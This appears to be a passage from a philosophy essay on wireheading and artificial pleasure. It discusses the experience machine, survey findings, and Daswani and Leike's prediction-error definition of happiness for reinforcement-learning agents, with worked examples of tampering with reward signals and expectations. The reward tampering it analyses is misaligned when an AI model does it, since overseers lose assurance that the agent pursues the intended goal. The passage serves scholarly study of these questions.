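The experience machine simulates a whole life, while wireheading stimulates the brain directly. If hedonism is true and the stimulation is pleasant, the simulated poems and friendships are unnecessary. Direct stimulation could provide more pleasure with less effort, and the person would be no worse off for having done nothing to earn it.

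Defenders of artificial pleasure can also argue that our reluctance to accept it is poor evidence against it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that risk aversion and status quo bias may explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life differs from wireheading in that its users know it is virtual and meet real people there.

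A better argument is that people whose lives are very bad, such as those with severe, incurable pain, might reasonably choose the machine even if they valued reality. The same could be true of a wire that relieved the pain. This shows that enough pleasure can outweigh the loss of reality, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost.

People also object less to artificial pleasure when it doesn't involve false experiences. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would use an experience machine, but 53% would take an "experience pill", which makes life more pleasant without changing what they perceive. The machine resembles input tampering, since it gives a person false information about the world, while the pill is more like a change to the reward program.

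Far fewer people accept a future in which everyone is wireheaded. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a world where every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure. Of the participants, 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that asking about everyone may prompt moral judgements rather than judgements about welfare, and that some participants may have imagined the pleasure as boring or disgusting.

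### Whether a reward signal is a benefit at all

The case for wireheading assumes that the wire produces pleasure. Pleasure is a feeling, desire is wanting something to be the case, and a reward signal is a number that drives learning. In people the three often occur together, though electrical stimulation can reinforce behaviour without being especially pleasant. An artificial agent might have the reward signal without pleasure or desire.

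Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, equate reward with pleasure but distinguish it from happiness. They define an agent's happiness at each step as its prediction error, $d = r + gV(s') - V(s)$, so the agent is happy when $d$ is positive and unhappy when it is negative. They leave aside whether the agent consciously experiences anything.

If an agent runs forever, its designers can add 100 to its reward at every step without changing how it ranks its options. It would be odd if this made the agent far happier, which is one reason not to equate happiness with reward. The argument doesn't work for every task, though. In the corridor of five squares, where reaching the goal ends the episode, an extra reward of 1 for every step would teach the agent to avoid the goal.

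Daswani and Leike divide happiness into "payout", which is how far the present reward exceeds expectations, and "good news", which is an improvement in the agent's prospects. In one of their examples, Alice joins a trial of a drug that brings intense pleasure but harms people in the long run, without knowing whether she is receiving the drug or a placebo. When the injections start to feel wonderful, she realises she is getting the drug, and she is unhappy. Suppose the pleasure exceeds her expectations by 1 but the value of her future is 5 lower than she expected. With a discount factor of $g = 0.9$, her happiness is $1 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$.

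Now suppose an agent stays in one state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Since $s$ and $s'$ are the same state, its happiness is

$$d = 1 + gV - V = 1 - (1-g)V.$$

While $d$ is positive, the agent raises its estimate $V$. Learning stops when $d = 0$, which happens when

$$V = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

With $g = 0.9$, the estimate settles at 10. If it starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, happiness begins at 1 and falls by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is about 0.37, and after 500 it is below 0.01. The calculation is the same whether each reward comes from a real diamond or from a picture taped to the lens.

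Tampering that doubles the reward makes the agent happier only for a while. The agent has learned to expect 10, so its first reward of 2 gives $d = 2 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 1$. The estimate then climbs to 20 and happiness returns to zero. If someone repairs the reward process, the reward drops back to 1 and $d$ becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 20 - 20 = -1$, so the agent is unhappy with the reward it used to receive. By the time its estimate has fallen back to 10, its total unhappiness equals the total happiness it gained from tampering.

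Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning the lottery or having a serious accident. But this result makes the definition unattractive as an account of welfare. An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step eventually learns to expect it, with an estimate of −10, and its happiness is also zero. If reward were pleasure and pain, endless pain would be no worse for the agent than endless pleasure once it had got used to it. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that the definition also doesn't explain why people differ in their usual level of happiness.

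The evidence for the definition is limited too. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone game in which people chose between sure rewards and gambles and repeatedly rated their happiness. They excluded people whose ratings never changed, which left 17,658. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56 for their model and 0.59 for a model based only on accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive because expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

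To have lasting happiness in this sense, an agent would have to tamper with its expectations. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step but fixes its estimate at 0, $d$ is 1 forever. Daswani and Leike note that such extreme pessimism would stop the agent from acting sensibly, and that an agent that maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

Their definition of happiness can't show that genuine and tampered rewards are equally good, because it assumes that happiness depends only on information the agent has. An agent that knows it has tampered may be less happy, but only if this knowledge lowers the rewards it expects. Someone who thinks the deceived businessman is worse off could accept the definition but deny that welfare consists only of happiness.

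Daswani and Leike cite Brian Tomasik's argument that even current reinforcement-learning agents could matter morally. Whether such an agent benefits from reward depends on what the agent is like and which theory of welfare is correct. On a hedonist theory, an agent that feels nothing gains nothing from any reward, genuine or tampered. A desire theory might still apply to an agent without feelings if it can have desires in the relevant sense. Then an agent that wants diamonds benefits from getting a diamond but not from a picture of one, while an agent that wants only the signal benefits equally from both.
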